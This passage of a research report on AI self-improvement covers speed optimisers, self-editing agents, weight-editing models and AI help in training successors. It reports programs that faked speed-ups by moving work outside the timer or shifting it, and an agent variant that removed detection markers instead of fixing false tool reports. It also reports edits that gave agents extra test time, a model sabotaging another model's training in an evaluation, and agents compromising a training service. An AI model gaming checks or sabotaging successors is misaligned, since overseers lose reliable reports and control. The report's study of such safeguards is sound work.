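The average speed-up was 1.83 times, compared with 1.23 to 1.37 times for three other automated methods. Average utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed that goes into useful training, rose from 17.4 to 30.0 percent. The setup with the lowest initial utilisation gained the most, which suggests that part of its gain came from replacing default settings that suited the model poorly.

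That gain also shows why the system keeps a memory model. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them later. Switching this off makes training faster, but for Gemma it exceeded the available memory by 18 GiB per chip and caused a crash. An ordinary search would have dropped the idea at that point. InfraRSI combined it with a setting that freed 14 GiB and with other code changes, and the combination worked.

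The language model's predicted speed-ups correlated negatively with the measured ones, so they were no help in ranking the options. In one case it predicted a 2 percent gain from compiling the model's code, but the measured gain was 55 percent. Much of the result therefore comes from the measuring apparatus, and a model that only reasoned about its own software, without measuring, would do much worse.

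The search quickly saves more computing time than it uses. One run on Qwen3.5-9B used about 7 chip-hours, including failed trials, and made training 1.74 times as fast. By the break-even rule, that is a net saving for any training run that would otherwise need more than about 17 chip-hours, or a little over two hours on the eight chips. This calculation excludes running the language model.

InfraRSI also saves what it learns for later searches, so one improvement can make the next easier to find. On Qwen3.5-9B, experience from other kinds of chip raised the final speed-up from 1.70 to 1.82 times, and the search got close to the best known result by its ninth trial. But this is one test on one model. When the system used all its eligible experience, not just experience from other chips, the final result was no better than starting with none.

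### Why the optimiser must not alter the task

An optimiser rewarded for speed will find programs that only appear fast. In the InfraRSI experiments, some candidate programs did part of the work after the timed period ended. Others used less precise arithmetic than the rules allowed, or shifted the timer. InfraRSI therefore fixes the model, the data, the amount of work per update and the permitted precision before the search begins, and runs 16 automatic checks on each result.

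When its developers applied those checks to 1,212 stored runs, 400 failed. Of these, 352 had crashed, reported errors or otherwise failed to run properly, so the 400 failures are not a measure of cheating. The 39 runs that failed only the checks on the numerical results of training are more worrying, because they would have looked like honest speed-ups to anyone who measured only time. The automatic checks missed the trick of postponing work until after the timed period, which was found only by reviewing the source code.

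*Sol-H3* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole method around this problem. Its system speeds up MiniMax-H3, an open model with 33 billion weights that generates video with sound. (The "Sol" in the name refers to an NVIDIA software engine, not OpenAI's model.) MiniMax-H3 turns random noise into a video over 49 passes. An automated loop measures how long each part of the computation takes, tries new kernels and memory layouts, and compares their speed and numerical output with those of a reference version.

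The loop is allowed to change how the chips carry out the computation, including the number format, but not the agreed procedure for generating the video, such as the number of passes. Without this rule, it could drop half the passes and report that it had doubled the speed, even though the video would be different and nobody could tell how much of the gain came from better software. With the rule, every accepted change speeds up the same procedure on the same hardware.

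The two kinds of gain are easy to confuse in the headline result. On eight of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, the time to generate a five-second video fell from 18.25 seconds to 1.434, a speed-up of 12.7 times. But an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose, let the fast version use 4 passes instead of 49, which alone is a 12.25-fold reduction in passes. Li and colleagues also designed a separate two-stage version, which drafts the video at low resolution and then refines it. It cut the time on a single chip from 152 seconds to under 7. They say that people came up with this two-stage design, while the loop did work that a program can check, such as the kernels and the communication between chips.

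One experiment isolates a gain attributable to the loop. Engineers can merge an adapter's weights into the main model to save time. On a 15-second video, merging cut generation time from 26.3 seconds to 24.8. However, many of the adapter's corrections were too small to survive rounding, and the merged model drew a different hairstyle on one character and left grid-like patterns in the picture. The loop's alternative kept the adapter separate and folded its last step into the next kernel. It took 25.6 seconds, 2.6 percent less than the original, and matched the original output byte for byte in the tests. The public version of the software still merges the weights by default.

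### A cheaper model is no cleverer

A version of Sol that costs 30 percent less to run will still fail at the same problems when it gets one try at each, so it seems odd to count the saving as progress towards more capable AI.

Few people who care about a hard problem stop at one try. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt and the budget covers ten attempts. Its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. With 1.44 times the output per dollar, the same budget covers 14 attempts and the chance rises to 51 percent. This holds only if the attempts are reasonably independent and a program can tell which one succeeded. Hacking often meets the second condition, because an exploit either works or doesn't. More attempts won't help if the agent has no chance of succeeding on a single attempt.

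The savings can also be used for longer reasoning. OpenAI reported that all three GPT-5.6 models improved markedly on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, as they reasoned for longer.

Experiments also benefit, up to a point. OpenAI says that its researchers commonly launch a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and that a faster service called Ultrafast is starting to let them fit several rounds into a working day. The service's speed, up to 750 tokens a second, comes from Cerebras chips, not from Sol's rewriting of its software. It speeds up only the reading and writing of text, so an experiment that needs eight hours of training still needs eight hours.

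The developer decides how much of the saving goes to research. OpenAI has passed at least some of it to customers as lower prices. If customers respond by sending more requests, those requests will occupy chips that could have run the next round of experiments.

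## Rewriting its own tools, instructions and weights

An agent that edits its own scaffold or weights can make each attempt at a problem better, which faster serving software cannot do. Because this editing is programming work, a better agent might also be better at editing itself, which would make the gains recursive. Experiments provide much stronger evidence that self-editing improves an agent's attempts at problems than that it improves the agent's later self-editing.

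### Agents that edit their own scaffold

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody has found a practical way to prove such things about a complicated AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, which runs on a language model with frozen weights and has two tools, a command line and a file editor. The system then repeats a loop:

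1. It picks a parent at random from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. A reasoning model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well enough.
4. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

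*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a re-analysis of the system's logs, gives the rule for the first step. An agent with score s and c children has a chance of selection proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5))/(1 + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children, its weight drops to 0.1. A childless agent that solves 20 percent of its tasks gets about 0.05, so weak agents are still selected occasionally. This was useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

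After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to Python software, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes were ones a human engineer might make, such as adding a tool for viewing a file by line numbers instead of all at once, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best. They also helped models that were not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

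Selecting an agent by its score on a set of tasks can inflate that score, as the Polyglot results show. The best agent solved 38 percent of the 50 tasks used to guide the search, but 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. Its gain was 16.5 percentage points on the full benchmark rather than 24, which is still large.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents became better at improving themselves, or only at the tasks, by running a version in which the original agent did all the editing. Its descendants improved at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is what we would expect if the better agents were also better editors, but the evidence is thin because the released logs contain only one run of each version on each benchmark.

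The agents also had no access to the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two other designs, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that let the agent edit the improvement procedure too. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. This comes closer to measuring how good the agent is at making improvements than its own test score does.

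### Replacing tests with a model's judgment

One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports that such a search can cost $22,000 or more, mostly because every new agent must be run on a set of test tasks. The paper's system, SIFT, first has a language model read the new agent's code alongside that of a strong existing agent from the archive and judge which is better. It makes up to ten such comparisons. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while running 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6.

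SIFT combines these verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each agent i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that the judge prefers agent i to agent j is

θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ).

An agent of strength 2 should therefore beat one of strength 1 in two comparisons out of three. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts so far, then uses the resulting ranking and any test scores to choose parents. It can build on a promising agent before that agent's tests have run.

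On Polyglot, SIFT produced an agent that scored 35.1 percent in under five hours, for about $150. Three repeat runs scored between 32.0 and 35.6 percent, all above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7. The $150 can't be fairly compared with the $22,000, which is for SWE-bench. The judge's contribution is uncertain, because a run without it scored 29.8 percent and a single score on Polyglot's 225 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points. Most of the time saved came from running edits and tests in parallel.

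In one case the judge clearly picked a better agent than the tests did. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the top-scoring agent in the search had solved 19 of 50 tasks, and the judge's choice had solved 18. Fu and colleagues then ran both on the whole benchmark three times. The judge's choice averaged 36.7 percent. The top scorer averaged 28.1 percent, slightly below the search's starting agent. Its main addition was a step for checking its own work, which the judge had flagged from the code as probably doing nothing under the default settings.

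The main risk is a judge that isn't good enough. When Fu and colleagues switched to an older model as judge, it ranked the agents about as well overall, but it ordered pairs among its own top five no better than chance. The judge in the best runs was also stronger than the model doing the coding tasks, so part of the gain came from outside the system. A developer trying to improve its most capable model has no stronger model to use as a judge. The experiments show that SIFT finds better agents, but they compared judges rather than editors, so they don't show that those agents are better at editing.

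### Who can change what

The developer of a closed model such as Claude keeps the weights on its own machines. Users exchange text with the model and can build any scaffold around it, as Zhang and colleagues did, but they cannot read or edit the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough chips can inspect the calculations inside the model, change the weights and run the altered version.

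Only the developer can therefore try the methods in the rest of this section on a closed model. Outside researchers have tested them on open-weight models from the Qwen family and did not need much hardware. One experiment below ran on eight chips, and another needed a single chip for a few hours per session.

### Programs that edit the weights

In ordinary training, an algorithm calculates how to adjust every weight. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had the model write the adjustment itself. In their method, SELFWRITE, the model first answers 500 new maths problems four times each. It can then read its answers and its activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes along the way.

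The prompt suggests how to use them. The model averages one layer's activations over the problems it got wrong, does the same for the problems it got right, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, which the model scales to length one and calls u. It then writes a program that replaces the layer's output matrix W with

W − α u uᵀ W.

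The new matrix works like the old one but removes a fraction α of what the layer would have written along u. With α = 0.5, it halves that component and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Mathematicians call such a change "rank one" because two lists of numbers determine it. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, that means 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. SELFWRITE allows combinations of up to 64 such changes per matrix and limits their overall size to a tenth of the matrix's.

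Eight separate sessions each produce one edit. A grading program tests every edit on 500 "gate" problems that the model never sees. If any edit improves the score, the system merges the best one into the weights, and the altered model writes the next round of edits.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) let a model of similar size run itself and test its ideas up to 20 times per session. The model then saw the result of one test on reserved problems and decided whether to submit or withdraw its edit. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a model more than thirty times smaller, which saw only summary statistics and a sample of its weights. The study tested this model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the harder competition problems of MATH500.

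| Study | Model | Final test | Accuracy before and after | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li | Qwen3.8-27B | 500 unseen problems, four answers each | 76.30% → 77.75% | None given |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 490 unseen problems, eight answers each | 57.2% → 63.8% in the best of eight sessions | Gain of 5.0 to 8.1 points (95% interval) |
| Ling and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B | GSM8K test set | 11.8% → 62.2% in the best run | Runs chosen in advance gained 24.7 points on average |
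| Ling and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH500 test set | 7.0% → 32.2% in the best run | Runs chosen in advance gained 7.7 points on average |

SELFWRITE's gain of 1.45 points amounts to 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Fan and colleagues found a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way for one of their weaker edits, measured with twice as many answers per problem. The gain may well be real, but it is hard to distinguish from no gain. The gate scores are worse evidence, because a batch of eight useless edits would usually include one that scored higher by luck.

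Fan and colleagues' 6.6-point gain is well outside the noise. The model gained 4.0 points in another session and an insignificant 0.5 in a third, and it withdrew in the other five.

### Whether later rounds still gained

On the gate problems, SELFWRITE's five generations gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. Zhang and Li published test scores only for the first and last models, so readers can't tell which generations helped on unseen problems. They conclude that the edited model remained an effective editor, which is a weaker claim than saying it became a better one. Their evidence for this weaker claim is the small gains on the gate problems.

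In each of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions, the model started from its original weights. The three edits it submitted scored 57.8, 61.3 and 63.8 percent, in that order, which Fan and colleagues present as a model that keeps getting better. But three unrelated results come out in rising order one time in six, so the sequence is no evidence of compounding.

To test this, Ling and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the original model wrote all the edits and only the copy answering questions changed. On average, this frozen editor did about as well as a model that edited itself. The luckiest runs kept improving for many rounds, but typical runs stalled.

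The likely reason is that the edits mostly fixed one fault. The small Qwen model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and it failed to finish about 90 percent of its answers. Almost all the answers that an edit corrected were ones the original model hadn't finished. The larger model had a milder form of the same problem, and on one question it repeated a single sentence 549 times. Its best edit added 0.5 to one group of settings in all 48 layers of a certain type, and the model then ran out of tokens less often. Once a model stops repeating itself, another edit of this kind has much less to fix.

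Random edits can also easily fix such a fault. In one of Ling and colleagues' comparisons on GSM8K, random edits reached 32.8 percent and the model's own edits 31.9 percent. The model did better than random search on MATH500, where random search found no improvement in the same number of tries. However, the model's stated reasons for its edits were often nonsense. One explanation was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from an answer to a maths problem.

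The larger model worked more methodically. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of it with noise, which left the copy unable to solve anything. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It compared the matrices, found one whose largest weight was 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. Accuracy recovered to 33 percent, against 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Capping only the faulty matrix would have brought it to 55 percent, so capping the other 19 lowered accuracy by 22 points. Under the same rules, models with 4 and 9 billion weights made random changes to themselves that left them unable to solve anything. Larger models seem to be better at this kind of repair, although the comparison rests on very few sessions.

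### Training on its own work

A more common way for a model to change its weights is to produce its own training examples. *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on research tasks such as testing a trading strategy on past data, where no program can grade the finished report. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, did the work, judged it and improved how it was done.

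For each task, the model writes a plan for a team of copies of itself, covering what each copy does, what it returns and the order in which they work. The copies carry out the plan, and the model compares the result with the best so far, revises the plan and tries again. It then runs the best plan 18 times and ranks the results. Up to 15 of the best work records per task become training data. The first cycle produced 119 records from eight tasks.

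Lee and colleagues delete the plan from the prompt before training, so that the model learns to organise its work that way without instructions. This worked. The model delegated work to a copy in 1 of 110 runs before training, 48 after one cycle and 87 after two.

Models from other companies then judged the work on three tasks that were not in the training data. They preferred the updated model's work to the original's in 53.9 percent of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9 percent after two. On public benchmarks, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, but fell from 37.3 to 35.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where programs check the work. That drop is about as much as scores vary between runs.

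This study has the best evidence that an improver itself got better. The model's judgments agreed with the outside judges' 73 percent of the time before training, 91 percent after one cycle and 93 percent after two. Lee and colleagues also had the original model carry out both its own plans and plans written by the model after one cycle. The outside judges preferred the results of the trained model's plans in 64 percent of comparisons. The original model did the work both times, so the difference must come from the plans. The improvement is more striking because the training data contained no examples of planning or judging as separate tasks.

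This result comes from only one swap after one cycle, and the model's planning remained the weak point. Using GPT-5.5 as both judge and planner sped up the search more than using it only as the judge.

### Why the task needs a reliable check

All of these systems throw away much of what the model proposes. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, 69 percent of the proposals were invalid, and the system kept only 12 percent of the rest. This can work if a program can sort good changes from bad ones with little effort. Each maths problem in SELFWRITE has a known answer, which lets the grader mark 16,000 answers to the gate problems in each generation from the eight candidate edits alone. Nobody could read 16,000 research reports, so Lee and colleagues had to rely on the model's own judgment, which at first disagreed with the outside judges more than a quarter of the time.

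The system being improved must also be unable to change the check. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to reduce a known fault in coding agents, which sometimes report using a tool they never ran. The test for these false reports relied on markers in the agent's output. One variant, number 114, improved its score by removing the markers, without fixing the fault. In SIFT, some proposed edits gave the agent more time or more retries in its own tests, so Fu and colleagues rejected any edit that changed the testing code. SELFWRITE's editor can see how earlier edits scored on the gate problems but cannot open the problems themselves.

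An edit can also pass a system's check and still make the system worse, even when the system hasn't tampered with the check. When Ling and colleagues' system used small batches of practice questions, accuracy on a separate set fell in more than 40 percent of the rounds in which it kept an edit. Larger batches reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Even an honest, accurate check will miss changes in anything it doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop rewarded only for benchmark scores could erode safety a little more with each generation. A maths test would not reveal that erosion. Fan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Removing that direction from the weights takes the same kind of rank-one edit that SELFWRITE uses to improve its maths.

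## Helping to build successor models

Editing a finished model's weights or scaffold yields limited gains, and larger ones usually come from training a new model. Researchers start with a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would improve a model's mathematics. They write code to test the idea on small models, then include the changes that work in a large training run. They monitor that run for faults and judge whether the new model is better than the last one and fit for release. At the leading companies, AI models now do most of the coding and much of the experimenting, while people still choose the questions and make the final judgments.

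### Choosing the question

OpenAI has measured which of these jobs its researchers hand to coding agents. It sorted the agents' output using the research group Epoch AI's division of AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, most notably in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. That share understates how much planning the agents do, because a decision takes fewer words than a program, but OpenAI also reports that people set its research priorities.

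The agents mostly get tasks that somebody has already defined. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford, thinks a truly self-improving system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks itself. He thinks today's models can't do this and that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). Yang said this in June, days before he was due to start work at OpenAI.

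### Writing the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that reach production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Other automatic tools produce some of the remaining lines, so people type only part of the remainder by hand.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because a line in a routine test counts as much as the line that makes a training run work. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic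 expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The quality of Claude's code has improved too, though opinions at the company differ. Many staff thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing, and human review has become a bottleneck.

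Anthropic has therefore automated some of the reviewing by having Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. People wrote much of that code, so the test didn't measure how well Claude catches the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

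### Running the experiments

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

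The starting code evidently left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading the multiples as speed-ups of real training. The comparison between models is sounder, since they all started from the same code. Four to eight hours of work doesn't show what an engineer could achieve in a month, so the comparison with people is less complete. The task also has a fixed goal and checkable results, so an agent can make thousands of attempts without anyone's help.

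Another Anthropic experiment, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, left more of the research to the agents. The score was zero if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. A group of Claude agents proposed their own hypotheses, shared their findings, and reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

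OpenAI studied how agents perform in everyday research, which is messier than either test. It used an automatic classifier to estimate how long each task its researchers gave to agents would have taken a person, and whether the agent succeeded. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across several bands of task length. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a one-line hint or a rescue, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work the person did. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which could make the agents look more reliable than they are.

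The ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI counts every eight hours of agent running time as one workday, so a researcher who leaves three agents running for a full working day adds three agent-workdays, whatever they produce. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that OpenAI's count of "researchers" also includes support staff. The change over time is more informative, because before June the agents' total running time was still less than the people's total working time. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though OpenAI had much more compute by then.

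### Watching the training run

Failures in large training runs can be tedious to trace. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the system with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

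OpenAI made its strongest claim about this kind of help in February 2026, when *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* called that model the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns in it and propose fixes. Engineers used them to improve the scaffold by finding errors in how it assembled the model's input and working out why it reused too little of its cache. During the launch, the model adjusted the number of chips to match traffic.

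The model improved "itself" only in a loose sense. Early versions helped people train and deploy later ones, and much of that help was maintenance rather than design. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) raises the same problem for the whole field, asking what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to.

The company's own tests didn't find a jump in research ability either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rules out a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, which it defines as the level of a capable mid-career research engineer. In one test, the model has to use code, logs and experimental data to find the causes of 20 real problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on this test and about as well on a test of changes to OpenAI's internal code. A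 model can evidently save its developer a lot of time on the next version without being a better researcher than its predecessor.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. It completed 80 percent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of attacks with many stages. The launch announcement says that OpenAI classifies the model as High in cyber capability, while the system card says OpenAI is treating it as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it reaches that level.

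GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities. This is a simpler explanation for its improvement at hacking than its role in building itself.

### Sol, Luna and the RSI index

Five months later, GPT-5.6 Sol took over a larger part of the work when it post-trained Luna. At the launch, OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, according to The Decoder. That sounds like a bigger job than the four person-weeks Jason Liu later estimated.

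Sol did only the middle part of the work, because people had already trained Luna on text and worked out most of the recipe, and a researcher had decided to apply it to Luna. The resulting model was also no more capable than Sol, though it was cheaper. If each model in a series could only train a weaker one, there would be no intelligence explosion.

To measure this kind of ability, OpenAI built an "RSI Index" from tests based on its own research work. Its published results include four of the tests:

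| Test | GPT-5.5 | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging research systems | 50.0% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen (writing chip code) | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT (training a small model) | 2.7% | 1.7% | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| PostTrainBench Lite (post-training another model) | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

Sol's index is 16.2 points higher than that of GPT-5.5, the previous flagship. Its biggest gain, about 32 points, was in chip code. Every model scored under 15 percent on NanoGPT, and the mid-range Terra did better than Sol on both NanoGPT and post-training.

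The index is hard to interpret. Sol's unweighted average on the four tests is 47.3, but its index score is 57.9, so OpenAI must weight the tests unevenly or include others. Luna scores below GPT-5.5 on three of the four tests but slightly above it on the index. The self-improvement threshold gives a clearer comparison with people, and OpenAI judged that no GPT-5.6 model had reached it.

### Judging the results

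Yang regards checking as the biggest obstacle. He argues that the process may stop after the first round if an AI can't tell whether what it has built is any good. Schlak says developers at Anthropic still have to check Claude's code line by line because too much of it doesn't work.

Anthropic's own data are more favourable. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded, so the figure depends partly on the ability that Yang doubts. Claude's judgment is easier to trust on whether a crash has stopped than on whether a new training method will still work in a much larger model.

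A model that helps build its successor could also damage it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, explicitly told GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage another model during training, for example by planting a hidden behaviour in it. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and did better than human specialists. Apollo didn't test whether the model could hide the sabotage from a watchful developer, and it found little deception by the model in other tests. This result measures the model's ability to sabotage, and it gives developers a reason to check a successor using methods that don't depend on the model that helped build it.

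People also still decide when to stop. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on a more capable model, Astra, because of early evidence about its hacking ability. The number of chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59 percent in the following week, but the total amount of training fell little because researchers gave other models enough extra compute to offset about 85 percent of the drop.

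### Flint, a model built with automated research

The company Recursive has tried to automate more of the process at once. Its paper *Introducing Flint* describes a laptop-sized coding model that a small team of people and agents built from scratch in under four months. Recursive's research system, the Eureka Machine, proposes ideas, writes the code for them, tests them and uses the results to decide what to try next. Recursive says the system contributed to nearly every part of Flint, including the data and the training recipe.

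Flint is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. According to the company, the Eureka Machine started from a design with 35 billion weights, 3 billion of them active at a time, and tested other arrangements. The design with the most promising combination of speed and coding ability had 40 billion weights but only 2.5 billion active, so the laptop processes about 17 percent fewer weights for each token.

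Next, the Eureka Machine searched for a way to store the finished weights in fewer bits. Developers usually keep the output layer, which produces the final scores for each token, at higher precision. The Eureka Machine cut it to 4 bits, because in a model with so few active weights this layer accounts for a large share of the data read from memory. It then trained the compressed model to imitate the full-precision one on answers the compressed model had written in advance. This took almost half as many training steps as Recursive's usual method, and the compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the original. Finally, it wrote the kernels that run Flint on specific laptop chips.

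These are real design decisions, and one of them went against common practice, so the Eureka Machine did more than carry out instructions. People still chose the goal of building a fast coding model for laptops, and progress toward that goal can be measured quickly with speed and test scores. It is unclear how people and the system divided the rest of the work. In the headline *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, Constantin (2026) credits AI with somewhat more of the work than Recursive does in its own account, which says that the system "helped" develop the parts.

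Recursive wants a research process that improves with each model it produces, and calls Flint a starting point. To pass the recursion test, Flint or something learned from building it would have to make the Eureka Machine better at building the next model. Flint itself is unlikely to do this, since Recursive advises users to split complex work into smaller tasks and warns that Flint may need more guidance than larger models. Recursive had raised more than $650 million to build a self-improving AI, but Jeff Clune, one of its founders, told Schlak in July that he put the chance of one at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five.

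### Teaching a model which changes to try

A research agent can test ideas quickly and still waste most of its compute on bad ones. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to choose better. In their method, LM2LM, a "proposer" suggests one change to the design or training of a small language model. A second model writes the code, and a training run measures the gain

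g = b − ℓ,

where b is the error of the standard recipe on text the small model has not seen, and ℓ is the error with the change. If g is positive, the change helped.

Training the proposer in the obvious way, by rewarding it for proposals with a high g, is far too expensive. In Lin and colleagues' example, training requires scores for 25,600 proposals. At 45 chip-hours each, that comes to 1,152,000 chip-hours, or more than $16 million.

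They replaced most of these runs with predictions:

1. They ran 100 real experiments and gave the records to GPT-6 Sol, which predicts the gain from any new proposal without running it.
2. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, suggests eight changes for each situation. Training makes the ones with above-average predictions more likely, with a bonus for unusual ideas and a penalty for repeats.
3. At three points in the training, the system runs the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rates highest and adds the measured results to its records.

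Without the third step, the proposer learns to exploit the predictor's mistakes. GPT-6 Sol initially overrated one change to the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) for a family of models called NanoChat. In a version of the system that never updated its records, that change grew from 30 to 79 percent of the proposals for NanoChat, although it made the models worse. By the end of a longer run, this version correctly predicted the better of two proposals only 37 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. In the full system, the first round of real tests revealed the mistake, and the change fell to 8 percent of proposals.

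Lin and colleagues then tested the proposer by running its suggestions on tasks it had not trained on. The table gives the results for ordinary language models, which generate text one token at a time. The gain is in thousandths of a bit per byte, where bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text.

| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% |
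| Qwen, with 300 experiment records to read | 4.04 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with the same 300 records | 6.15 | 29.6% |
| Qwen, after LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% |

The trained Qwen model took more risks than GPT-6 Sol with the records, but its successful ideas were strong enough to nearly triple the average gain. It also did better on a family of models that was entirely absent from its training, gaining 53.72 against 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with the records. So it had learned something more general than tricks for particular models. The whole procedure, including the proposer's training, cost about $56,000, slightly less than the 300 experiments for the other method.

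The experiments were small. At Lin and colleagues' price of about $14 per chip-hour, those 300 runs averaged about 14 chip-hours each. A change that helps at that size may not help a frontier model. The system relied on two stronger models from OpenAI, one to predict and one to write code. The proposer never worked on a model like itself, so its better judgment did not help improve the next proposer.

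### Is choosing problems the decisive skill?

If people still supply the judgment, the models may only be assisting, and AI progress may depend on people as much as before. Anthropic has tried to measure the gap between the models' judgment and its researchers'. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

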